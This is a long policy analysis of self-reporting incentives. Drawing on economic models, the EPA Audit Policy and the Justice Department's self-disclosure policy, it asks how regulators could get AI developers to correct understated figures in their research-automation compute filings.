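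Livernois and McKenna (1996) found in *Truth or Consequences?* that when firms must report their own pollution, lower fines for polluting can increase compliance. Heyes explains this with the example of a factory whose pollution-control machine has come unplugged. To report the problem, the factory has to plug the machine back in. If the fine for the pollution itself is too heavy, the owner says nothing and the machine stays off. So the regulator should keep a wide gap between the fine for polluting and the fine for hiding it, even if that means lowering the fine for polluting. A high automation figure isn't an offence, but a law that halted development at 48% would work much like a heavy fine on the figure. It would give developers more reason to understate the figure and less reason to correct it.

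How a regulator treats a developer in the future can also change *c*. Stafford models a regulator that sorts facilities into a trusted group and a targeted group, and inspects the targeted group more often. If the regulator offers lighter inspection later to firms that disclose accidental violations, firms check themselves more and disclose more. Under plausible conditions they may also commit more *deliberate* violations, because disclosing small accidents can substitute for obeying the rules elsewhere. An AI regulator could likewise lower *c* by promising not to single out developers that correct their filings, but it would give up some of the scrutiny that catches deliberate understatements.

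In principle, a government could go beyond a waiver and pay developers for accurate reports. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models banks that report suspicious transactions to a shared system, which pays them according to how accurate their reports turn out to be. In the model, banks report truthfully if the payment exceeds the cost of compliance plus the loss from leaking information, which grows with how much a report reveals about the bank's own data. A developer worried about showing rivals its compute faces a similar loss. But the scheme also works only if the truth emerges independently of the bank's reports, for example through a subpoena or a loan default. No event like a loan default would reveal an AI developer's compute share, so a regulator could not score the filing's accuracy without examining the logs.

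### When it's better not to know

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows its filing is wrong. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, ask why a company would look for its own violations. Their opening example is the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, which discovered during a costly review of its operations that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found by itself.

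In their model, a firm doesn't know what harm it is causing until it pays for an investigation, after which it can fix the problem or leave it. The investigation produces documents and potential whistleblowers, so the regulator is more likely to detect an unfixed problem if the firm has investigated it. An example shows that ordinary fines can't deal with this properly.

Suppose a leak does $1 million of damage and costs $600,000 to fix. The regulator has a 30% chance of detecting it if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at about $3.3 million so that a firm that has investigated faces an expected fine of $1 million, equal to the damage. That firm will fix the leak, because the repair costs less than the expected fine. But a firm that hasn't investigated faces an expected fine of only $500,000. By staying ignorant, it saves $100,000 plus the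 cost of the investigation, and the leak goes unfixed even though the repair would cost less than the damage.

Some problems cost more to fix than the damage they do. A firm would sensibly leave those alone even after finding them, so investigating only doubles its chance of paying a fine. Companies complain mainly about this effect. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that firms also pay too little for staying ignorant of problems that are worth fixing, which the public debate had missed.

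The incentive to stay ignorant could be stronger for research-automation reports. Under the state laws' good-faith exception, a developer that forgot a cluster despite sensible checks pays no fine. Suppose it is now deciding whether to check the old filing against its job logs. If it doesn't, its expected fine for that filing is zero. If it does and finds 48%, it must either take on the burden of correcting the figure or repeat a number it knows to be false in its next report. A full waiver doesn't change this comparison, because the developer already pays no fine if it doesn't check. The exception's reasonableness test helps only if someone can show that the developer avoided an obvious check.

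A leaking factory also leaves traces outside its fence, such as ethanol in the air, that a regulator can measure without the firm's help. The share of compute that agents use is visible only in the developer's systems, if the developer built them to record it. If the job-sorting software misclassifies the agents' experiments, the correct figure may not exist until someone repairs the software, and a developer that fears the answer can leave it unrepaired. The less the developer knows, the less likely the regulator is to detect the error, which makes *pF* smaller for any fine. Penalty credit can't solve this without a separate duty to keep records detailed enough for an examiner to calculate the figure.

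A firm pays for every check but saves on fines only when the check finds a violation. The penalty for disclosed violations therefore has to drop below *pF* to cover the checks that find none, a result Murphy and Stranlund credit to a later paper by Innes. If the expected fine is $50,000, a reconciliation costs $20,000 each quarter, and half of the filings contain an error, the developer spends $40,000 on checks for each error it finds, so the reduced penalty can't exceed $10,000. If only a quarter of the filings contain an error, it spends $80,000 per error, and even a full waiver wouldn't make checking worthwhile. A lower penalty for disclosed violations also makes violations cheaper overall, so firms take less care to avoid them.

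Murphy and Stranlund tested these predictions in a computer laboratory. Participants chose how much of their earnings to give up to make an accident less likely, and faced random audits and fines. In six of the seven versions of the game they could also report their accidents, sometimes only after paying to find out whether one had happened. When participants knew for free whether they had had an accident, reducing the penalty for reported accidents could produce many reports without making them less careful. When they had to pay to find out, getting many reports meant more accidents. A laboratory game is very different from compliance work at an AI company, but the results support the basic theory, including its prediction that encouraging reports can lead to more accidents.

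### Making ignorance cost more

Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is a higher fine for firms that didn't investigate, large enough to offset their lower chance of detection. In the leak example, the fine would be about $3.3 million for a firm that had investigated and about $6.7 million for one that hadn't. The expected fine is then $1 million either way, so a firm can't reduce it by not investigating.

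Regulators often can't tell whether a firm investigated, so the article suggests using clues such as how the regulator found the violation. Suppose again that detection is 30% likely after an investigation and 15% likely without one. Suppose also that 70% of detections at firms that investigated involve a revealing internal document, compared with 20% at firms that didn't. If the regulator fines a firm four-thirds of the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't, both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm they caused. (The article's text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its equations require four-thirds.) A developer would therefore face a lower fine if examiners found the error in the company's own reconciliation memo than if they had to work it out from raw logs.

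A fine could instead depend on whether the firm would have corrected the mistake if it had known. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this inverse negligence, since it punishes a firm for what it failed to find out. The forgotten third cluster is a natural candidate. An analyst could have included it in a few minutes, so a regulator could add a surcharge if nobody compared the agents' hours with the total.

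They also consider a discount for disclosure, the option closest to penalty credit, but are wary of it. The discount works in their model because a firm that discloses cannot lie, and a firm that hasn't investigated has nothing to disclose. Real firms might disclose minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. A developer could correct a figure from 30% to 33% for that reason, and the regulator could detect this only by checking the logs itself.

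### Where the models fit AI developers badly

Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that no legal limit constrains fines, but a $1 million cap does. If the ordinary fine is already at the cap, the state can't impose their higher fine on firms that don't investigate. It can create a difference only by lowering the fine for firms that do, and that reduction again can't exceed the capped fine.

Their schemes also need someone to estimate how much an internal investigation raises the chance of detection. They suggest asking the firms in an industry, since each firm would know its answer was one of many and would have little reason to lie. This works with thousands of factories, but with five or six frontier developers, each company's answer would visibly affect the rule it has to follow.

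The regulator has to maintain the threat of examination even when self-reporting works. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme every violator reports itself, so everyone the regulator goes on to examine is innocent. A budget officer would be tempted to cancel the examinations, but the reports would then stop. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the necessary spending on these examinations to that of a peacetime army. In a 2006 model by the economist Lana Friesen, which Stafford summarises, firms must pay to learn whether they are in violation and generally don't check every time, so the regulator has to keep inspecting.

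The models also treat a company as one person who bears every loss and receives every benefit. In a real company, the offer of a smaller penalty may suit the company but not the person who has to act on it. The officer who signed the 30% filing without looking at the dashboard might lose their job over the correction, while the shareholders would pay the fine for staying silent.

But the models may understate how honest people are. Heyes notes that statistical estimates typically predict some honest reporting even without enforcement, and that a fairly small group of firms that always report truthfully can overturn some standard results. Some researchers at AI companies care a great deal about accurate reporting, as the July letter on pacing suggests. They might need little more than a legal way to correct an error without getting their employer punished.

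## What does the EPA's Audit Policy show about correcting reporting errors?

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations. This Audit Policy applies to every federal environmental law that EPA administers, but companies mostly use it to disclose missing or faulty paperwork. More than half of the violations they disclose fall under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release. The policy is therefore a close precedent for corrected filings on research automation. Companies have steadily used it to make cheap corrections, but there is little evidence that it leads them to make costly ones.

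### What EPA waives and what it keeps

EPA splits a civil penalty into two parts. One part takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it didn't buy. The other, the gravity-based penalty, punishes the violation. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets out the current terms. A company that meets its nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty, and one that meets all but the requirement to have found the violation systematically pays a quarter of it. In both cases EPA can still collect the economic gain, though it may waive small amounts.

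Suppose a violation saved a company $20,000 and carries a gravity-based penalty of $100,000. The company pays $120,000 if EPA catches the violation, $20,000 if the company finds it in an audit and discloses it, and $45,000 if the company finds it by chance and discloses it.

These terms work much better for violations that saved the company little compared with the punishment. With a 5% chance of detection, the company in the example expects to lose $6,000 by staying silent, so it has no financial reason to pay $20,000 to come forward. If the violation had saved it only $2,000, silence would cost $5,100 on average and disclosure $2,000. At a 5% chance of detection, the punishment has to be more than 19 times the gain for disclosure to cost less than silence, even with the full waiver and no other costs. A company that forgets to send in a form usually saves very little, so missing forms easily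 meet this condition. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, likewise notes that disclosure pays best when the economic benefit is a small part of the fine.

EPA had sought to recover companies' gains from violations in less than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018). EPA may have been lenient, or companies with large gains may not have disclosed their violations.

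EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the policy's other conditions, even if it didn't find the violation through systematic discovery. This doesn't apply if senior managers knowingly took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it, and the Justice Department can prosecute regardless of EPA's recommendation. The Audit Policy is guidance for settlements, so a company can't enforce it in court.

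### The nine conditions

Under the systematic discovery condition, the company must have found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, meaning documented, continuing efforts to prevent and catch violations. A developer that compared its filings with its job logs every quarter would probably meet an equivalent test. If an engineer noticed the forgotten cluster by chance, the developer would get the 75% reduction instead. This difference gives companies an incentive to look for violations.

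Under its voluntary discovery condition, EPA gives no credit for violations that a company finds through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law requires. For example, large polluters with permits under Title V of the Clean Air Act must certify at least once a year that they comply with their permits, and violations they find while doing so generally don't qualify (EPA, 2021). The condition concerns only how the company found the violation, so a company that found one by choice can still get credit even if the law then required it to report it.

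Under EPA's terms, AI developers could therefore still receive credit if the law required them to correct known errors, but not for errors found through checks the law required. If a law required developers to reconcile each filing with their job logs, any error found this way would not qualify. Neither would an error found in Illinois's mandatory annual audit.

The company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it. Until 2000, EPA allowed ten days. Discovery happens as soon as anyone who works for the company or acts on its behalf, at any level, has good objective grounds to think that it may have broken the law. The test is whether a prudent person with the same information would have thought so, so an employee's sincere failure to see the problem doesn't extend the deadline.

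Suppose the engineer who wrote that 30% looked low had seen the dashboard showing 48%. Under EPA's rule, the 21 days for disclosure would probably start when the engineer saw it, even if nobody opened the engineer's message. A company doesn't need to be certain, because it can disclose that it "may have" broken the law and investigate afterwards. If it finds a violation at one site and runs the same equipment in the same way at another, EPA expects it to disclose the likely violation there at the same time. By analogy, a developer that finds its job-sorting software misclassified agents' work in one quarter would also have to disclose the likely errors in its reports for other quarters in which it used that software.

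This deadline also limits credit for deliberate violations, although none of the nine conditions mentions intent. The manager who sees 48% and files 30% has discovered the error on the day of filing, so three weeks later the company is too late for credit, even if it sincerely regrets the false report. However, the company supplies the discovery date, so the rule depends on the company reporting that date honestly.

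To earn credit under the Audit Policy, a company must disclose a violation before an agency starts an inspection or investigation or sends it a request for information. It also loses credit if a whistleblower has already told the government, if a third party has filed a complaint or given notice of a lawsuit, or if an agency was about to find the violation. Such an event at one facility doesn't automatically disqualify the company's others. EPA may make an exception for a company that didn't know it was under civil investigation and acted in good faith. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could no longer earn credit once an agency had requested its job logs. ARI's blueprint leaves this point open.

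The Audit Policy gives a company 60 days from discovering a violation to fix it and certify that it has done so, and the company must also repair any harm. EPA allows more time for repairs that need new equipment, and it doesn't automatically refuse credit for a violation that can't be undone, such as shipping hazardous waste without its papers. An AI developer should rarely need 60 days to replace a wrong figure, unless it first has to rebuild the records behind it.

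**Prevention of recurrence.** The company must agree in writing to take steps against a repeat, which can include better audits.

The Audit Policy gives no credit if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the facility in the previous three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the previous five. The three years run from the day the government notifies the company of the earlier violation. An earlier violation counts even if the company received credit for it.

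This would be strict for developers that file quarterly. One that received credit for correcting a misclassification of agents' work could not receive it again for a similar mistake in its next twelve filings, which span three years. But if it found the same mistake in four old filings during a single review, EPA's approach would treat the four as one disclosure. EPA turned companies away for a corporate pattern of violations in less than 1% of cases between 1995 and 2020.

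EPA gives no credit for violations that caused serious actual harm, may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, or broke the terms of an order or settlement. The agency refused credit because of harm or danger fewer than a dozen times among nearly 28,000 facilities. One of those cases involved an employee's death.

The company must cooperate by giving EPA the information it needs to judge whether the other conditions apply, and must not hide or destroy evidence. EPA has promised since 1986 not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations, so a company that audits itself isn't automatically handing evidence to prosecutors. EPA can still demand the information it needs if it has independent evidence of a violation.

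### The automated system

By 2015, companies were disclosing more violations than EPA could promptly resolve. EPA's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015) moved almost all civil disclosures to a website that replies automatically. It left the nine conditions unchanged but sorted disclosures into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | EPCRA violations that meet every condition, except failures to report chemical releases and violations with a significant economic benefit | Everything else, including EPCRA violations that the company found by chance |
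| Automatic reply | A notice that resolves the violation with no penalty | A letter acknowledging the disclosure |
| Decision on credit | Immediate, provided the disclosure is accurate | Only if EPA later considers enforcement |
| Time to correct | 60 days, with no extension | 60 days, 30 more on request, and up to 180 in total with a justification |
| EPA's review | Spot checks | Screening for crimes and imminent hazards |

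Companies with 100 or fewer employees can use a separate policy with longer deadlines. Buyers of existing facilities can disclose outside the website on more generous terms.

EPA limited the automatic waiver to EPCRA violations partly because it had long experience with them and partly because it can easily confirm that a company has complied. An inspector can compare an inventory form with the chemicals on the shelves. A corrected compute share would be harder to check, because a regulator would have to go through the job logs and decide which jobs were autonomous.

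A company that discloses after day 21 automatically receives an ineligibility letter. It can upload an explanation, and EPA will take the disclosure into account if it considers a penalty. Companies that disclose late therefore have some reason to come forward, but EPA doesn't promise them a particular penalty reduction.

EPA's website also covers mistakes in the disclosures themselves, using the example of a company that means to disclose several years of missing EPCRA reports and accidentally leaves one out. Once the system has sent its automatic reply, the company can't revise its disclosure. It can only upload documents that correct the facts, and these don't change the reply. A developer that corrected 30% to 33%, and then found that the figure should have been 48%, would need a better procedure than this.

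Since officials review few disclosures closely, the system relies on companies' own certifications. The EPA Office of Inspector General, in *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022), warned that the agency couldn't ensure that its screening caught serious problems such as criminal conduct. According to Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022), the weakness is in the screening of Category 2 disclosures. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Increases Scrutiny of Self-Reporting Through the eDisclosure System* describes one disclosure of a chemical release that had forced people nearby to evacuate, which would probably have made it ineligible for credit. The Inspector General acknowledged that such cases were rare, and the agency agreed to most of the office's recommendations.

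The Audit Policy remains in force in 2026, and EPA lists the same incentives and conditions on its website. In a memorandum of December 5, 2025, EPA gave self-reporting a larger role in enforcement. Geis and Patel (2026), in *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy*, report that in it EPA encourages companies to audit themselves and report what they find, and tells staff to rely more on informal help and less on formal action. They also cite evidence that formal enforcement has declined under the current administration. If companies come to expect fewer penalties, the waiver will be worth less to them, so the agency may be weakening their incentive to self-report.

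### What EPA's counts measure

EPA (2021) reports that more than 10,000 entities disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities under the Audit Policy between 1995 and 2020. More than half of the violations concerned reporting under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA). From fiscal year 2016 to 2020, the EPA's disclosure website received between 499 and 622 disclosures a year, and 55.3% of the violations disclosed there were under EPCRA.

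Other published counts roughly agree. According to a note on JD Supra, the number of disclosing entities rose from 532 in 2018 to 635 in 2019, slightly above the website's highest annual count. The gap may be due to buyers of facilities who disclosed outside the website, or to the difference between fiscal and calendar years.

A large number of disclosed violations can come from a small number of mistakes. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) shows this with an EPA newsletter. In 1998 the agency highlighted 600 violations disclosed at 314 facilities. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 of them because it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. EPA then settled with ten other telecommunications companies over 1,300 more violations, again mostly reporting failures. GTE's disclosure may have prompted its competitors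 to check for the same problem, which would be a benefit, but the 1,811 violations are closer to one industry-wide oversight.

None of these totals shows what share of violations companies disclose. Five hundred disclosures a year could be most of the reporting errors that companies know about or a tiny fraction of them. The totals also don't separate companies that never filed a report from those that filed a wrong one. The GTE disclosures, like many others that Pfaff and Sanchirico describe, concerned missing reports. Filing a missing report is easier than telling a regulator that a signed figure was false, so the EPCRA totals probably overstate how readily a developer would correct a figure from 30% to 48%.

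### Are the disclosed violations minor?

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations in the paper files of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Reporting and record-keeping accounted for 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of those EPA found. Disclosures of actual emissions were rare.

A missing report can matter more than a small leak, for instance when firefighters don't know what a warehouse contains. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines that EPA proposed before any reduction for disclosure. The disclosed violations were less serious by this measure too.

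The comparison is between violations that companies chose to disclose and violations that EPA chose to pursue. If inspectors concentrate on emissions, the second group will contain few paperwork errors, and the gap will look larger than it would in a comparison with all violations. The two economists also had to use their own judgement to classify the disclosed violations, and they had no violation type for thousands of the ordinary cases. These problems could change the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of the difference between 91.5% and 17.0%.

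Companies use EPA's programme to correct the kind of error that would concern a regulator seeking accurate reports, but they do so partly because little depends on EPCRA reports. A telephone company that reports its batteries late can go on using them, whereas a developer that reports 48% might have to tighten security or pause a project. A large correction to research automation may therefore affect a developer more like admitting an emission than filing an overdue inventory.

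### Do inspections prompt disclosure?

Researchers have reached different answers, largely because they compared disclosers with different groups. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that regulators caught in the same period. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy. Large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones, and reporting violations were more likely than emissions or permit violations to come to light through disclosure.

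However, every company in the comparison group had been caught, many presumably because regulators were already watching them. If inspections also push companies to disclose, this design would tend to hide that effect. It also can't show how either group differs from companies that broke the law without disclosing it or getting caught.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Stafford found in federal data on hazardous waste that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more often than those with little risk of inspection. Both results fit the economic models of self-reporting, but regulators target facilities where they expect violations, and those facilities may disclose more partly because they have more violations to disclose.

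Companies' own accounts also suggest that the prospect of inspections encourages audits. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said that one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. More than half of the respondents said they would audit more in return for lower penalties, though they had an interest in saying so while EPA was deciding how much to reduce penalties.

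### How do disclosers fare, and do they improve?

Stafford also found that facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected in later years. The drop was larger for facilities with poor compliance records than for those with good ones, because facilities with poor records would otherwise be inspected more often. She concluded that companies may be able to disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement.

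Inspecting disclosers less would be worrying if companies were disclosing minor violations to distract regulators, as Pfaff and Sanchirico feared, but the data can't establish this motive. Regulators may have inspected disclosers less because disclosure was a fair sign that a facility was well managed, or because the same change in management led a facility both to disclose and to improve.

Short and Toffel later found that regulators shifted their attention away from disclosers and that the disclosers' compliance and environmental performance improved, which suggested that they had earned the reduced scrutiny. By contrast, an analysis of 178 chemical industry facilities found that those that used the Audit Policy had much the same emission trends afterwards as those that didn't. Formal enforcement was the best predictor of lower emissions.

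The two results may be compatible, because a facility can follow rules better without releasing fewer chemicals. Companies choose whether to disclose, and researchers can only partly adjust for their reasons. For example, a company whose new management had already decided to clean up would disclose old violations and then improve, even if the Audit Policy had no effect on its behaviour.

EPA's own evaluation had the same weakness, more obviously. In its survey of companies that had used the programme, 88% said they would use it again and none said they wouldn't. The survey didn't show why other companies had stayed away.

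### Which parts would suit a handful of AI developers?

EPA needs automatic replies because it receives hundreds of disclosures a year. Five developers filing quarterly would send a regulator only 20 reports a year, so officials could read every correction. They could ask for the messages and logs that show when a developer discovered an error instead of accepting its word. A short deadline would then be more useful than it is at EPA, where officials may never verify the discovery date.

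With so few AI developers, nobody could measure whether penalty credit worked. Even with thousands of disclosures under the EPA's policy, researchers have struggled to separate its effect from the character of the companies that use it. If five AI developers made three corrections in a year, the credit might be working, or the regulator's definitions might be confusing.

EPA publishes settlements under the Audit Policy and generally expects to release disclosures on request, and companies may not submit confidential business information through the website. Outsiders can therefore look for patterns that officials miss. ARI's proposed filings, by contrast, would be confidential, so corrections presumably would be too. Developers would have less to fear from rivals and customers when they corrected a figure, but journalists and researchers could not see whether a company kept correcting its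 figures in the same direction and ask why.

A company that wants to settle both federal and state claims has to disclose to both governments. In some states, however, EPA has signed agreements under which each agency generally intends to defer to the other's resolution. Federal and state AI regulators could make similar agreements, but the attorneys general would have to join them.

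## What does the Justice Department offer companies that report themselves, and do they benefit?

The EPA's Audit Policy mainly waives civil fines, but a manager who sees a figure of 48% and reports 30% to a federal agency may have committed a crime on the company's behalf. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Since March 2026 it has promised not to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, helps with the investigation and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. An AI developer could probably qualify even though the law already required it to file an accurate figure, but it would have to confess to prosecutors as well as correct the filing. It is less clear whether companies benefit from coming forward, because researchers can study only the cases that reached the public record.

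### From foreign bribery to nearly all corporate crime

The policy grew out of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials. For decades, companies that reported their own bribes hoped for leniency but had no published terms to rely on. In *The Disclosure Calculus*, Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026) trace the change to a pilot programme that the department's Criminal Division started in April 2016. A company that reported a bribe, cooperated and reformed could avoid prosecution, or get up to 50% off its fine if prosecutors still wanted a criminal settlement. A company that cooperated but had not reported itself could get at most 25% off.

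The department made the programme permanent in November 2017. In January 2023 the Criminal Division extended it to all its corporate cases and raised the maximum fine reductions to 75% and 50%. A company that met every condition still got only a "presumption" that it would not be prosecuted. In May 2025 the division changed the policy to say that it "will" decline to prosecute such companies.

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice adopted the policy for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which has its own leniency programme. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026), the new text is nearly identical to the May 2025 version. A few of the changes would matter to a developer correcting a filing.

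### Three possible outcomes

The best outcome is a declination, a formal decision not to prosecute. The next best is a non-prosecution agreement, in which the department brings no charges as long as the company keeps its promises. Prosecutors must normally offer this agreement to "near miss" companies, which cooperated and reformed but did not qualify for a declination. For companies that did less, prosecutors choose the outcome they think appropriate, but the discount on the fine is capped.

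| | Declination | Near miss | Prosecutors' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Companies that disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and reformed, with no aggravating circumstances | Companies that cooperated fully and reformed, but whose good-faith report didn't count as voluntary or whose case has aggravating circumstances | All others |
| Criminal fine | None | 50% to 75% below the low end of the sentencing range | At most 50% off |
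| Other terms | Company gives up its gains and compensates victims; the department publishes the decision | Agreement lasts less than three years, with no outside monitor | Prosecutors choose |

The sentencing range comes from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which set a minimum and maximum recommended fine for each case. If the range starts at $10 million, a near-miss company pays between $2.5 million and $5 million. The May 2025 policy fixed the cut at 75%, so the same company would have known it would pay $2.5 million.

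A company that says nothing, gets caught and then cooperates fully can also have its fine cut to $5 million, the same as a near-miss company that gets the smallest discount. Even compared with the largest discount, staying silent costs less on average unless the chance of detection is above 50%.

A declination is worth more, but the company must give up everything it gained from the crime (full benefit recapture). At a 5% chance of detection, a company that would pay $5 million if caught does better with a declination than with silence only if its gain was below about $263,000. The same 19-to-1 ratio applies to the EPA's full waiver. The calculation leaves out legal fees, which make confessing more expensive, and the harm a conviction would do to the business, which makes silence riskier.

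### What counts as voluntary and prompt

The National Law Review's *The DOJ’s New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the policy's five-part definition of voluntary self-disclosure. The company must report in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department. The department must not already know about the misconduct, and the company must not have had a prior duty to tell the department about it. The report must come before an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation. The company must also prove that it reported "within a reasonably prompt time" after becoming aware of the misconduct.

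The department sets no fixed deadline for self-reporting. In 2023 the head of its corporate enforcement unit said it had treated most companies that disclosed within about six months as timely. The chemicals company Albemarle disclosed about nine months after finding evidence of bribery, and the department ruled that too late. A developer that files quarterly could send two more filings within six months, and understating its figure again in either would be a new offence. The EPA's 21-day limit would therefore suit a correction much better.

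The department encourages companies to report before they finish investigating. The Criminal Division's head, Tysen Duva, warned that a company that waits can lose its chance if a whistleblower or a social media post reveals the misconduct first, Compliance Week reported. The aviation services company AAR missed full credit even though it reported promptly and did not know that the government was aware of the bribery. Foreign media had already covered irregularities and another source had alerted the department, so prosecutors did not treat the report as voluntary. AAR still got 45% off its fine. A developer likewise could not be sure that it was the first to tell prosecutors about an understatement.

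An exception to this rule covers internal whistleblowers. Before 2024, a company's disclosure no longer counted as voluntary once an employee had threatened to go to the government. Now, if an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the department, the company can still qualify, even if the employee went to the department first. The company must report the conduct as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after receiving the internal report. Under the May 2025 policy, it could take the full 120 days even if it could have reported sooner.

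Suppose the engineer who wrote that 30% looked low also told the department. The company has arguably "received" the engineer's message even if nobody opened it, so its 120 days could run out before anyone notices. It is also unclear whether the exception would apply. The exception belongs to a three-year programme, begun in August 2024, that pays whistleblowers for tips on certain crimes. These include foreign bribery and some health care fraud, and the department has since added sanctions evasion and tariff fraud. None of these obviously covers a false report on research automation. The exception's wording doesn't limit it to tips that could earn a reward, but a developer would be the first to test this.

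### Cooperation, reform and aggravating circumstances

The 2026 policy kept most of the definitions in the May 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. A company starts with no credit and earns it step by step. To cooperate fully, it must hand over all the relevant facts it knows, except those protected by legal privilege, without waiting for prosecutors to ask. It must also name everyone involved, whatever their seniority, and make staff available for interviews.

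A developer would therefore have to explain to prosecutors who chose the 30% figure, who had seen the dashboard, and who told staff to use the narrower definition of an autonomous job. The regulator may need only the 48% figure.

Reform requires the company to analyse and address the cause of the misconduct, run an effective compliance programme, and discipline those responsible and supervisors who failed to prevent it. The company must also keep proper business records, including messages on apps that delete them automatically. For a research-automation filing, those records would presumably include the job logs.

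Aggravating circumstances can keep a company from getting a declination even if it does everything else right. They include the seriousness of the offence, how widespread the misconduct was within the company, the harm it caused, and the company's criminal record. The 2026 policy counts any criminal resolution in the past five years, and older ones if the misconduct was similar. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute after weighing these circumstances against the company's cooperation.

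Until 2025 the Criminal Division also listed executives' involvement. That mattered to General Cable, a manufacturer that reported its own bribery and in 2016 received a 50% cut in its penalty instead of a declination. Senior executives had knowingly failed to put controls on payments to third parties, and the company had made more than $50 million in profits from the scheme. The current list doesn't mention executives, but prosecutors could still count their role towards the seriousness of the offence. At a frontier developer, the people able to change the automation figure would probably be fairly senior.

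### Is a correction voluntary if the law already required an accurate figure?

If a developer was required to file an accurate figure, prosecutors could argue that correcting an inaccurate one is only doing late what it already had to do. Whether this argument rules out a declination depends on the "prior duty" condition, which the department has narrowed over the past decade.

According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Issues New FCPA Guidance and Launches Self-Reporting Pilot Program*, the 2016 pilot gave no credit for a disclosure that a company "is required to make, by law, agreement, or contract". A later policy for US attorneys' offices, now superseded, also excluded disclosures that a regulation or an earlier settlement required. The November 2024 policy of the Justice Department's Criminal Division was still broadly worded, requiring that the company had "no preexisting obligation to disclose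 the misconduct" to anyone.

In May 2025 the division added the words "to the Department of Justice" to its rule on prior duties to disclose, and the 2026 policy keeps that limit. A duty to report to another agency therefore no longer seems to disqualify a company. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER bill, developers' summaries go to state offices and the Commerce Department, not to the Justice Department. On the plain wording, a developer that confessed to prosecutors would be making a voluntary disclosure and could get a declination.

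The broader wording would have made this harder, though not impossible. A lawyer could have argued that the developer had to give the government the 48% figure but did not have to disclose that a manager knew it and reported 30%. That argument would have been weaker if the statute also required the developer to correct errors it discovered, since the developer would at least have had to reveal that its filing was false.

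Under the current wording, a prior duty to report could still limit a developer to the near-miss tier in two ways. The developer may have promised to report further violations when it settled an earlier case with the department, or Congress could write a reporting law that sends corrections, or copies of them, to the attorney general. In either case, the developer would already owe the information to the department. It would still get a non-prosecution agreement and a cut of at least 50% if it acted in good faith and met the other conditions. But a drafter who added the attorney general to a list of recipients for convenience could take away the main reward for coming forward.

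### Correcting the filing does not tell the prosecutors

A developer could also easily make the mistake of reporting the 48% figure only to the Commerce Department, which would leave it with no promise of a declination. Under a footnote added in 2026, disclosures made only to regulators, state or local governments, or civil enforcement agencies "generally do not qualify". Prosecutors may accept one made in good faith if they think it appropriate, and they may count any such disclosure as part of the company's cooperation and reform.

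It might even lose the chance of one. If Commerce officials notice that the figure has jumped and pass the file to the Justice Department, prosecutors will already know about the misconduct when the developer's lawyers call. A developer that suspects a crime therefore has to approach prosecutors before it corrects the filing or at the same time.

This could delay corrections. If the analyst simply forgot a cluster, there is no crime to report to prosecutors. But if the signing officer ignored the dashboard, the company's lawyers will want to know whether the officer had seen the 48% figure or had only failed to look. WilmerHale points out that a company may not want to give up a good-faith defence for a near-miss settlement and a substantial penalty. A cautious company would find out what everyone knew before sending anyone a new figure, which could take months while the regulator relies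 on the old one.

Prosecutors may also ask a company to delay steps such as interviewing staff, to avoid disrupting their own investigation. Since March 2026 the policy has allowed companies to take any steps the law requires if they give the department enough notice. A firm legal deadline for corrections would therefore stop lawyers from treating the investigation as a reason to wait.

### A corrected lie is still an offence

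The general federal false-statement law makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to a federal agency about something material. The offence is complete when the company makes the statement, and the law has no exception for correcting it later. By contrast, one federal perjury statute protects some witnesses who take back false testimony in the same proceeding, before it has affected the outcome or come to light.

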